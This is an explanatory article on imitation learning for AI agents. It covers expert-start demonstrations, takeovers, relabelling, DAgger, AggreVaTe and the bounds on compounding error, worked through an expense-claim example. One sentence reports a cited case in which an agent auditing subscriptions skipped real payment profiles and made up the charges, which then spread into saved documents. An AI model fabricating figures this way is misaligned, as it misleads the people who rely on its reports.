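# Where human demonstrations should start when correcting an AI agent's mistakes

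## What are the choices when a person shows an agent what it should have done?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, so nobody has to write rules for it. A recorder stores what the expert sees and does, and the program learns to respond in the same way. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists among the early successes ALVINN, a 1988 Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to drive a vehicle from images. The same approach now trains robot arms and language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a request, then repeatedly operates software and reads the result.

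The person giving demonstrations has to decide where each one begins. Demonstrations usually begin at the start of the task. The alternative is to begin in a situation the agent has reached, often by making a mistake, and show what it should do from there.

### One expense claim, four kinds of help

Suppose an agent files an expense claim for a business trip in 20 steps. It reads the company's rules, opens the form and starts entering receipts. At step 6 it books the hotel bill to the account for training courses, although the rules put hotels under travel. The form accepts the entry. The agent then enters the taxi and the meals, attaches the receipts and, at step 20, submits the claim with one wrong line.

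Real test tasks of this kind are much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, includes a reimbursement task in which the agent must read a table that matches expense types to account codes, check amounts against bank records and fill in the form. In the run the paper traces, the agent is still looking up the employee number at step 139. Another benchmark, *OS-Marathon* (2026), has expense reports that grow with the number of receipts, so an early mistake can affect many later steps.

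The learner is the agent in training, which papers on language models call the "student". The expert is the person or program whose actions the learner should copy. Here the expert is a clerk from the accounts department, but *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) notes that it can also be a scripted controller or an already trained program. A state is the situation in which the learner or the expert picks an action. A policy is the rule for picking, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. A rollout is one run of a policy from the start of the task to its end.

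Here $s_k$ is the state just before step $k$. The form is still correct in $s_6$. The agent makes its mistake at step 6, so $s_7$ is the first state with a wrong account in it.

The clerk can ignore the agent's attempt and file the whole claim from an empty form. This is an expert-start demonstration, in which every state results from the expert's own actions. It yields 20 pairs of a state and a right action, and the standard way to use them is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised training. The learner's parameters $\theta$ change so as to make the clerk's actions more probable, that is, to reduce

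$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i^* \mid s_i),$$

where $a_i^*$ is the clerk's action in state $s_i$ and $N$ is the number of recorded pairs. A careful clerk never books the hotel to the wrong account. The recording therefore holds no state with a wrong account in it, an instance of covariate shift, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts.

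Any help that the clerk gives at a state the learner's own actions reached is an on-policy correction. One form is relabelling, in which the clerk never takes the mouse but reads the log of the finished run and writes the right action beside each step. The DAgger algorithm collects its data this way. For steps 1 to 5 the clerk's labels match what the agent did, and for step 6 the label is the travel account. In $s_7$ the right action is to reopen the hotel line and change the account. Because the clerk's labels can't change a finished run, the account is still wrong in $s_8$ and $s_9$, and the right action there is the same repair. If the clerk instead labels each later step with the next ordinary entry, those labels are wrong because they assume the account has already been fixed.

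The clerk can also stop the agent after step 6 and take the mouse, which is called a takeover or intervention. From $s_7$, the clerk corrects the hotel line, enters the remaining items and submits, in about 15 actions. Only the first of the 15 states in which the clerk acts results from the learner's actions alone, because every later one also depends on what the clerk did. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of language-model agents that learn from stronger models, gives a formula for this: if the training set keeps an average of $m$ expert actions per takeover, a fraction $1/m$ of its takeover states come straight from the learner. Fifteen expert actions therefore contribute one such state if they come from a single takeover, and five if they come from five takeovers of three actions.

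The clerk can also go back to step 5 and continue from there. The learner reached $s_5$ by its own actions, so this too is an on-policy correction, although nothing has gone wrong yet at $s_5$. The training data depend on how the clerk goes back. If the clerk deletes the bad entry by hand while the recorder runs, the data include $s_7$ and a way to recover from it. If a program restores a saved copy of the form, the data include only 16 correct actions from a state without errors, much like the last part of an expert-start demonstration. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records the return by hand, using robot arms. An operator who sees a failure coming steers the robot back to a familiar position and then completes the current part of the task, and the learner trains on both movements.

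| Kind of help | First state with an expert action | Who operates the form | Wrong account in the recorded states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim afresh | $s_1$ | Clerk throughout | No |
| Relabelling | $s_1$ of the learner's run | Learner throughout | Yes, from $s_7$ to $s_{20}$ |
| Takeover at step 7 | $s_7$ | Learner, then clerk | Yes, until the clerk repairs it |
| Back to step 5 | $s_5$, or $s_7$ if the clerk undoes the entry by hand | Learner, then clerk | Only if the clerk undoes the entry by hand |

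### Where help starts, who acts and who calls for it

These four kinds of help combine three independent choices: the state where help starts, whether the expert controls the agent or only labels its states, and who decides that the agent needs help.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* varies the starting state. The learner runs until a switch step, then the expert takes over. A full demonstration is the case where the switch comes at step 1. The paper's main recipes draw the switch step at random from the steps of the run. On the expense claim, 6 draws in 20 would have the clerk take over before anything had gone wrong.

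A learner can take two lessons from a mistake, how to avoid it and how to recover from it, and the state where the demonstration starts determines which one it gets. *PivotOPD* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, gives separate corrections for each. A teacher model provides the right action for the turn where the learner went wrong, then a recovery action for each of the next few turns. Relabelling can likewise cover both lessons in the expense claim. A clerk who restores the saved form teaches only the lesson of $s_6$, that hotels go under travel, while one who takes over at step 7 teaches only the lesson of $s_7$, how to change an account that is already wrong.

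On the matter of control, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, assumed that people give better answers when they have uninterrupted charge of the machine, since a driver who merely supplies labels gets no response from the car. In their driving experiments the expert takes over by turning the steering wheel and hands back by pressing a button. Control also comes in degrees, which is the province of work on shared autonomy. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) models a user who only nudges the robot, so that the action it carries out and records is

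$$a_{\text{done}} = a_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{user}} - a_{\text{robot}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{robot}}$ is the robot's own choice, $a_{\text{user}}$ is the user's, and $\alpha$ ($0 < \alpha \le 1$) is the strength of the nudge. At $\alpha = 1$ this is a takeover. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the recorded "correction" is 70% the robot's own action, so a learner that copies it mostly repeats what it already does.

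Labelling can also be combined with control. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), the expert model gives an action for every state of a run, and a random draw at each turn determines whether the software receives that action or the learner's. The actions the software receives determine which states come up, and the learner copies the expert's action in each of those states.

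The gating rule sets when a takeover begins and ends, and a person or a program can apply it. Relabelling needs a similar rule for choosing which states to relabel. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, sorts earlier work by whether the expert relabels the whole run, relabels parts that an automatic measure selects, or steps in at will. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds robots that request help. It calls the authority to collect data, the timing of queries and the weighting of samples "separate choices".

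Who decides when a person takes over is a separate choice from where the demonstration starts, but it does affect the starting state. Our agent has little reason to ask for help at step 7, because the form accepted its entry. A clerk who glances at the screen may well miss one plausible code among many, notice it on a last look before submission, and take over in $s_{20}$. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this delay as takeover depth, the number of steps taken since the root cause of the failure. It defines the root cause as the first step that spoiled a task which could still have succeeded and that the agent never reversed. In the expense claim the root cause is step 6, so a takeover in $s_7$ has depth 0 and one in $s_{20}$ has depth 13. A deeper takeover can also mean more work for the person. In one of the paper's cases, an agent auditing subscriptions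 skipped seven real payment profiles at step 14 and made up the charges. Fifty steps later the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post, and an expert who edited only the post would have left the memo wrong.

Many comparisons change two of the three choices at once. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten students teach a robot to push one object clear of its neighbours. In one condition they gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller, from ordinary starting positions. In the other they gave 20 such demonstrations, then watched 40 of the robot's own runs at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. The conditions differ in both the states covered and who controlled the robot, so either could explain a difference between the trained robots. The driving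 comparison in *HG-DAgger* also changes two things. It tests against DAgger, which makes a weighted random choice at every moment between the person and the program as driver. The two methods therefore differ in what decides who drives and in how long the person keeps control.

A controlled test of where demonstrations should start would have the same clerk use the same mouse to complete an empty form and one the agent left half-finished, with the same rule for assigning cases. Few studies are this closely controlled. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* notes that recent training recipes for language-model agents "often bundle several choices", and it gives each choice its own setting: when to switch to the expert, how long the expert continues, which runs to keep and how many attempts to make per task.

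### The expert inherits the learner's history

A language-model agent's state includes more than what is on the screen. Li and colleagues define it as the original request plus every earlier action and its result, where actions include the model's written reasoning and its tool calls. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* divides the situation into the condition of the software and the text the model can read. At $s_7$, the form in the software lists the hotel under training. The text may include a sentence from step 6 in which the agent argued that a hotel next to a conference centre must be a training cost. The clerk can quickly correct the form, but the sentence stays in the record, and the learner will read it before every later action.

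When a stronger model takes over from the agent instead of a person, it reads the agent's earlier steps as its own. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) switch from the learner to an expert model partway through software-repair tasks. They keep the whole history, changing only its format to suit the expert, and don't tell the expert that another model produced the earlier steps. In training, they keep the learner's own turns in the input but leave them out of the loss. The learner thus practises doing the right thing after it has made a mistake, as it will have to when it works alone.

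The split between software and text also complicates going back. If the clerk restores the form to step 5 but not the text, the agent has a record of an entry that no longer exists, so to return cleanly the clerk has to cut the text as well. Long tasks can create the opposite mismatch. In their work on computer-use agents, Hu and colleagues let the model see only the 20 most recent screenshots. Our 20-step claim would just fit. In a longer one, the wrong account would remain in the form after the screenshot of the agent entering it had dropped out of view, and whoever took over would have to look for it.

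### What to hold equal

The clerk's time is the scarce resource, and it is hard to measure. A fresh claim takes 20 recorded actions, the takeover about 15, and the return to a saved step 5 takes 16. But the clerk who took over at step 7 first had to watch steps 1 to 6, and perhaps several other runs in which nothing went wrong. Relabelling takes 20 written answers, each of which requires some reading, but the clerk doesn't have to operate the form.

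Published budgets use different units, and some leave out part of the expert's work. Kelly and colleagues counted labels, with 10,000 to start and about 2,000 more for each method in each of five rounds. *RaC*, a robot study, sets its budgets in hours or frames of recorded data. *MoE-DAgger* (2026), a study of human corrections to a robot that pushes objects, compares methods using equal amounts of time in which a person actively controls the robot. The corrections it kept for its two tasks total 112.55 and 127.55 seconds. Rejected attempts and retries are logged but count towards neither the training data nor the matched budget, so a method that needed many tries would appear to take no more human time than one that needed few. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* counts everything the expert model generates, including what the researchers throw away, and counts the retained training text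 separately. This method is fairer, and researchers could also use it with human experts by timing all their work.

Which starting states produce the better agent for a given amount of expert time? The better agent completes more tasks correctly when it starts from the normal beginning without help. If the clerk spends an hour on half-finished forms with wrong accounts in them, that hour is not available for fresh claims with foreign currencies or missing receipts, and the agent may need either kind of demonstration.

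## Why do small mistakes compound, and how can expert answers at the learner's states stop it?

A learner trained by behaviour cloning may pick the expert's action in 99 of every 100 states the expert visits and still get a third of a long task wrong. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such a learner's expected loss can grow with the square of the task's length. In ordinary supervised learning, one prediction has no effect on the next input, so errors grow only in proportion to the number of predictions.

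### The learner's actions change what it sees next

A driver's steering determines the next view of the road, whereas a program that sorts photographs gets the same next photograph even if it mislabels the current one. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that can only steer left or right. Eventually it steers differently from the person who taught it, the car leaves the middle of the road, and the camera records images unlike most of those in the training data. The learner makes more mistakes on unfamiliar images, so the car moves towards the edge of the road, where there is almost no training data.

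Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states in the expert's runs, averaged over all steps, and $d_\pi$ the same for a learner with policy $\pi$. Behaviour cloning reduces the learner's error on $d_{\pi^*}$, but the learner's success depends on its error on $d_\pi$. The learner's policy causes the difference between the two distributions, called covariate shift, so every change to the policy also changes the states the learner needs to do well on.

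Bagnell rules out two more familiar explanations for why such a learner fails in a driving game. A linear model is adequate for the task, so the learner's model isn't too simple. The learner also hasn't overfitted, since its error on recordings held back from training is close to its training error. Even a very large set of demonstrations doesn't keep the learner on the road.

The low error on recordings can be misleading. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. A driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so the learner can predict the recorded driver very well by repeating the previous action. But once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The paper distinguishes two ways an action can affect later decisions: it can change the world, or the learner can read it directly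 as an input. Both are possible in the expense claim, where the form holds the wrong account and the agent rereads its own sentence about the conference hotel.

### One error in a hundred steps

Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it is still in states the expert would visit. In the worst case it never gets back after its first error, and every later step is wrong too. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation for this case. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, because the learner must first get $t-1$ steps right. It then spoils $T-t+1$ steps, counting its own. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore

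$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;=\;T-\frac{(1-\epsilon)\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^{T}\right)}{\epsilon}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 37.2 wrong steps. If the learner instead recovers immediately from every error, each error affects only one step and the expected number is $T\epsilon = 1$. Both learners have the same error rate on the expert's states.

| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the learner never recovers | Wrong steps if it recovers at once |
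|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

When the task doubles from 10 to 20 steps, the figure in the middle column rises almost fourfold, as it would if errors grew with the square of the task's length. The rise is slower for long tasks because a run of 200 steps can't contain more than 200 wrong ones.

The agent in the expense claim went wrong at step 6 of 20 and never repaired the account. A clerk would have repaired it at any later step, so by this way of counting the agent got 15 steps wrong, although the finished claim has only one bad line. The theory also works with any other cost between 0 and 1 per step, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$.

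The general result also drops the assumption that errors are equally likely at every step. Let $\epsilon$ be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, averaged over the $T$ steps. The probability that it departs from the expert at least once in a run is at most the sum of the error rates at the separate steps, which is $T\epsilon$. A run in which it does depart can cost at most $T$ more than the expert's. Multiplying the two gives the bound

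$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon .$$

With the numbers above, the bound is 100 extra wrong steps out of 100, so it rules out nothing. A learner can reach this bound. If it always errs at step 1 and nowhere else on the expert's path, its average error rate there is 1 in 100, but if it never recovers, all 100 steps are wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites two earlier constructions in which the number of extra mistakes grows quadratically with the number of steps. In one, the learner predicts each element of a sequence from the previous one. The formula for this construction gives about 29 mistakes in 100 for the same $\epsilon$, fewer than the 37 above because a second mistake can cancel the first.

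Most learners fall between the two columns of the table. One that needs five steps to recover from each error will have just under five wrong steps in 100. For this reason, Bagnell advises reading $T$ as the time over which one mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the whole run. An agent that files 50 claims in a day, each from an empty form and with 20 decisions per claim, makes 1,000 decisions. If nothing carries over between claims, the relevant $T$ is 20.

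### Asking for answers where the learner goes

It's enough for demonstrations to cover the situations the learner will actually reach, but those depend on its policy, which in turn depends on the data. Bagnell objects to demonstrating every possible situation instead, because there are far too many and perhaps no policy the learner can represent would handle them all.

Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work avoids this circularity with an algorithm called forward training, which builds a separate policy for each step of the task. The expert first demonstrates step 1, and the learner trains a policy for that step. The learner then performs step 1 itself, and the expert demonstrates step 2 from the state the learner reached. At step $k$, the learner runs its first $k-1$ policies before the expert takes over. Each policy therefore trains on the distribution of states in which it will later act, and if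 an early policy makes errors, later ones can learn from the expert how to repair them. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and the method gives no usable result until the last is ready.

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) uses the same idea with a single policy for all steps. It runs in rounds, and $\hat\pi_i$ is the learner's policy in round $i$.

1. Start with an empty dataset and any initial policy $\hat\pi_1$.
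2. In round $i$, form the policy that will act, $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the expert's action goes through with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner's otherwise.
3. Run $\pi_i$ from the start of the task to the end, once or several times.
4. For every state in these runs, record the expert's action, whichever action was carried out.
5. Add the new pairs of state and expert action to all those from earlier rounds.
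6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole collection, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
7. Go back to line 2. After the last round, test all the policies on fresh runs and keep the best.

Line 4 is the difference between DAgger and behaviour cloning. If the learner drifts to the left-hand kerb in round 3, DAgger adds images of the kerb to the dataset, paired with the expert's steering to the right. In round 4 the learner may handle the kerb but fail at a later bend, so the expert's next answers cover that bend. Line 5 keeps the earlier examples in the dataset so that the learner doesn't forget them while it learns from the new ones.

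In early rounds, a policy trained on little data makes many mistakes and may spend its runs in states that a better policy would never reach. The mixing parameter $\beta_i$ lets the expert act some of the time, which keeps the runs closer to useful states. Ross and colleagues typically set $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round consists of ordinary expert-start demonstrations and needs no initial policy. After that, $\beta_i$ can shrink geometrically, for instance as $0.5^{\,i-1}$, or drop straight to zero. If it drops to zero, the learner acts alone in every later round and the expert only relabels the states it visits.

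The expert's chance of acting at each step, $\beta_i$, has to shrink towards zero because even a little help from the expert changes which states come up. The probability that the expert never acts in a run of $T$ steps is $(1-\beta_i)^T$, which is less than 1 in 100 when $T = 100$ and $\beta_i = 0.05$. Kelly and colleagues note that keeping $\beta$ at 1 turns DAgger back into behaviour cloning.

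They also warn that when a human driver's steering takes effect only some of the time, the driver experiences something like a lag in the controls and may compensate by driving differently, so the learner copies behaviour the driver wouldn't normally show. There is also no way to know a good $\beta$ in advance, and trying out values on a real vehicle is expensive. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), a robotics paper, still reports that constant switching makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give corrective input.

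### Why the growth becomes linear

The guarantee for DAgger has two parts. The first concerns any policy $\pi$ that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states in its own runs. Imagine a series of runs in which the learner performs the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. At $t=0$ the expert does everything, and at $t=T$ the learner does. Moving the handover one step later replaces a single expert action with a learner action. If the two agree in that state, the total cost stays the same. If they disagree, it rises by at most some amount $u$. Adding up the $T$ replacements gives

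$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon .$$

The factor $u$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert act. Then $u$ is an upper bound on $Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))$, the extra cost of one wrong action, over all actions and all states the learner may reach. When $u$ is small, the expert can recover from any single mistake at little extra cost.

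In the expense claim, the clerk needs about 15 more actions after the wrong booking at step 6, compared with 14 after a correct one, so this mistake adds about one action. Submitting the claim half-finished could add far more if someone then has to withdraw it by letter. Because $u$ must be at least as large as the number of actions the worst single mistake adds, one irreversible button can make it large even when nearly everything else is easy to undo.

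The second part uses online learning to explain why DAgger finds a policy with a low error rate on its own states. Online learning is the study of programs that make a choice in each round before getting feedback on it. A program's regret is its average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the single fixed policy that would have done best over those rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, is no-regret if the loss has a suitable shape. The usual condition is strong convexity, which roughly means that the loss curves upwards like a bowl around a single lowest point.

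In DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is the disagreement with the expert on the states from that round's runs. Once $\beta_i$ has become negligible, those are the learner's own states, and $\hat\pi_i$ hasn't yet trained on them. Let $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$ be the average loss, over the data of all rounds, of the best single policy the learner can represent. No regret then means that the policies' average loss on their own states comes close to $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. Combined with the first part, this gives the main theorem of Ross and colleagues. After a number of rounds of order $uT$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and with unlimited runs in each round, some policy $\hat\pi$ in the series satisfies

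$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_{\text{best}}+O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ is a remainder that doesn't grow with $T$.

With $\epsilon_{\text{best}}=0.01$, $T=100$ and $u=1$, the middle term is 1, the same as for the learner that recovers at once. The square disappears because the error rate is measured on the learner's own states, which include the steps after a mistake. An error rate measured on the expert's states doesn't cover those steps, so the analysis has to assume the worst for all of them. On the learner's states, each disagreement with the expert adds at most $u$ to the total, and there are $T\epsilon$ disagreements on average.

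If $u$ is itself of order $T$, the bound is quadratic again. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this with three small tasks in which every state but one has a cost. DAgger's loss is of order $T\epsilon$ when the expert can return to the cost-free state in one step, $kT\epsilon$ when it needs $k$ steps, and $T^2\epsilon$ when it can never return. Behaviour cloning can incur $T^2\epsilon$ in all three tasks, because even where the expert could return, the learner has never seen it do so.

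Other theorists have since shown that no algorithm can remove the dependence on recoverability. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues construct tasks in which a learner that may question the expert in every run still has a loss proportional to $T^2$. The learner has to guess in states that never came up during training, and it cannot recover from a wrong guess there. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) adds the assumption that one wrong action adds at most $\mu$ to the loss, where $\mu$ is the paper's symbol for $u$. For a task with $|S|$ states and $n$ runs, the best possible interactive learner then has a worst-case loss of about $\mu|S|T/n$, while any learner with only recorded demonstrations can still have a loss of about $|S|T^2/n$. This gap is a worst-case result for learners that treat every state and time step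 separately. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) narrows it considerably for learners that use the same policy at every time step and can represent the expert's policy.

### When the learner can't match the answers

The theorem doesn't guarantee that $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$ is small. According to Bagnell, either DAgger produces a policy that performs about as well as its training error suggests, or the training problem becomes too hard and the error stays high. If the best policy still disagrees with the expert on 30% of the aggregated data, the bound allows 30 wrong steps in 100 even with $u=1$, which is nearly as many as the cloned learner that never recovers. A developer can tell which outcome has occurred from the error on states from the learner's latest runs. Persistently low error there is evidence that the policy drives well. Low error on an expert's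 recordings is not enough, because the same policy may still drive off the road.

The error may stay high because no policy the learner can represent matches the expert, a problem called misspecification. A missing input can have the same effect. Bagnell describes a small drone that used DAgger to learn to fly through a dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining crashes, the drone dodged a tree, the tree left the camera's narrow field of view, and the drone flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. The pilot could remember the first tree, but the drone's policy reacted only to the current image. More answers from the pilot in those states would not have helped, and Bagnell suggests giving the drone a memory.

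The learner's early failures can also raise $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$. DAgger never discards data, so if a poor policy spends round 2 in strange situations, every later policy has to fit the expert's answers there too. If a later policy's capacity is limited, this makes it somewhat less accurate elsewhere.

The theorem also guarantees only that one of the policies is good, and it may not be the last. Choosing one of them at random for each run has the same guarantee on average, and Bagnell finds that taking the last usually works. With only a few runs per round, the basic version of the proof needs on the order of $T^2$ rounds, or 10,000 for a task of 100 steps before any constants, while the first experiments used 20. The formal no-regret results cover fairly simple models, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but not deep networks. Bagnell supports using DAgger with deep networks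 on the grounds that many learning algorithms are stable enough in practice.

### A kart, a plumber and handwritten words

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on three problems. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear model steered a kart moving at constant speed, setting the steering five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point, and the game then returns it to the middle of the track. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 images.

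Extra laps driven by the human did not improve behaviour cloning. The laps were all much alike and showed little about how to recover from the edge of the track. Bagnell puts behaviour cloning at 3 to 4 falls per lap. SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, starts with the expert in charge and gradually hands over to a random mixture of learned policies. It still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger hardly ever fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. The methods received the same number of answers from the human, so the difference comes from their starting states rather than the amount of data, though nobody reported how long the human took over each answer.

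The second test used Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner saw only features of recent images and chose which of four buttons to press. Each round added 5,000 examples, again for 20 rounds, and the score was the distance covered in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of what to do right next to one. DAgger's learner also got stuck there in early rounds, but it then received the planner's answers for that position.

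DAgger reached 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 with $\beta_i = 0.5^{\,i-1}$. Ross and colleagues suspect that occasional expert actions gave this small advantage by freeing Mario when early policies got him stuck against a wall, which kept near-identical examples from filling the dataset. With $\beta_i = 0.9^{\,i-1}$, progress was much slower, and the score was still rising when the experiment ended. Even the best version covered only about 70% of an average stage, probably in part because a linear model using images can't reproduce the choices of a planner with access to the game's internals.

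The third problem was handwriting recognition, with about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters. The program reads a word from left to right and uses its guess for one letter to help predict the next, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Reading each letter by itself gave 82% accuracy. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied in training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger instead trained with the program's own guesses as that input, including the wrong ones, and reached 85.5%. The gain is modest, as expected when a mistake changes only a small part of the next input. SEARN, a related older algorithm, did about as well with its best settings.

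Only the kart experiment used a human teacher. The planner could supply any number of answers without taking up anyone's time, and the letters already had correct labels. These experiments show that answers at the learner's states can stop errors from compounding, though the kart was tested on only one track. They don't settle whether giving such answers is a better use of a person's time.

### AggreVaTe prices a mistake by letting the expert finish

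DAgger's training loss treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always steers straight ahead, which is very easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff at once could therefore agree with the expert in nearly every state of its run. In the guarantee, $\epsilon$ is then tiny and $u$ is huge, but training only reduces $\epsilon$.

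Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (from "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), records the consequences of mistakes. The first round starts from the expert's own runs. In each later run, the program picks a step $t$ uniformly at random, and the current learner acts up to step $t-1$. At step $t$ the program tries an action $a$, which may be a bad one, and the expert completes the task from step $t+1$. The run yields one training example with the state, the time, the action tried and the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from there to the end. As in DAgger, the examples accumulate over the rounds. The learner trains on them to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

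If the program tries the training account at step 6 of the expense claim, the clerk's completion shows that the error adds about one action. If it tried "submit" instead, the completion would show a much more serious error. DAgger would have recorded only two disagreements. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that DAgger is a special case of this method. If the only cost is the distance from the expert's action, the expert incurs none after taking over, so the cost-to-go is just the present disagreement.

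The guarantee for AggreVaTe has the same form as DAgger's, with an extra cost that tends to $T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ as the number of rounds grows. There is no factor $u$ because $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ already measures the cost of errors. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* defines this term relative to the expert's own choices and notes that it can therefore be negative. A learner that sees the cost of each action may find one with a lower cost than the expert's choice, so it can outperform the expert, which is not a goal of pure copying.

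AggreVaTe gets little data from a lot of expert work. In a task of 100 steps, the expert performs about 50 actions per run on average, and AggreVaTe keeps only one number from them, while 50 answers under DAgger make 50 training examples. If the program picks the trial action at random, the bound for one version of the method also grows with the square root of the number of possible actions. Mario's four buttons allow 16 combinations, which is manageable, but an agent that writes free text has too many options to try at random. Later takeover schemes for language-model agents structure their runs the same way, but the learner copies the expert's actions after the handover, so all 50 become training data and nobody needs to score the run.

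Ross and Bagnell also describe a case in which the expert's completions mislead the learner. Two roads lead to a destination, a short one along a ridge with cliffs on both sides and a long, safe one. The expert drives the ridge without trouble. Suppose no policy the learner can represent will stay on the ridge, but some can follow the long road. Whenever the expert takes over near the junction, the ridge gives the better result, so AggreVaTe teaches the learner to head for it, and eventually the learner falls. SEARN's original design has the current learner finish the run, which would expose the danger, but Ross and Bagnell consider this impractical for imitation learning, and people who use SEARN usually substitute the expert's results anyway.

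## When is help at the learner's states worth its extra cost?

DAgger's guarantee replaces behaviour cloning's quadratic bound with a linear one, but Foster and colleagues showed that the quadratic bound is too pessimistic for most modern learners. Comparing the two bounds therefore exaggerates the advantage of answers at the learner's states over ordinary demonstrations. Under conditions that many projects roughly meet, behaviour cloning also has a linear bound, and no interactive method improves on it in general. Anyone who pays an expert to watch the learner's runs needs a reason to think that the task falls outside those conditions, or that the expert's time should be counted differently.

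### Why cloning can avoid the square

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent and $|\Pi|$ their number, which the theory takes to be finite. A run earns a total reward between 0 and $R$. The expert always takes the same action in the same state, and its policy belongs to $\Pi$. The learner trains on $n$ complete demonstrations with the log loss, the formula $L(\theta)$ given earlier for the expense claim. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

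$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The paper calls this shortfall regret. The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect regret through $R$ or $|\Pi|$. A task that gives up to 1 point per step has $R=T$. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ because each step multiplies the number of possible combinations. A neural network that uses the same parameters at every step avoids this growth.

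The older argument combines two bounds. The learner's average error rate on the expert's states is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/n$, and an error rate of $\epsilon$ can reduce the total reward by up to $RT\epsilon$. Each bound is tight on its own, but no policy reaches both. The error rate gets as high as $\log|\Pi|/n$ only if the learner errs at every step of a few rare runs, and then it loses at most $R$ on each of them. Reaching the second bound would require only one error on the expert's path in each of those runs, which would make the average error rate $T$ times lower.

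Foster and colleagues count runs that contain a mistake, rather than individual mistakes. If the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same random events, they visit the same states until they first disagree. The share of runs with a disagreement, $p$, is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so covariate shift doesn't affect it. Each demonstration, whatever its length, counts as one test of the policy. A policy with a given $p$ agrees with all $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, so it's unlikely that any of $|\Pi|$ candidates with $p$ far above $\log|\Pi|/n$ agrees with them all.

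Ignoring constants, with $T=R=100$, $\log|\Pi|=10$ and 1,000 demonstrations, the old bound allows a shortfall of up to 100 points out of 100, while the new one allows up to 1 point.

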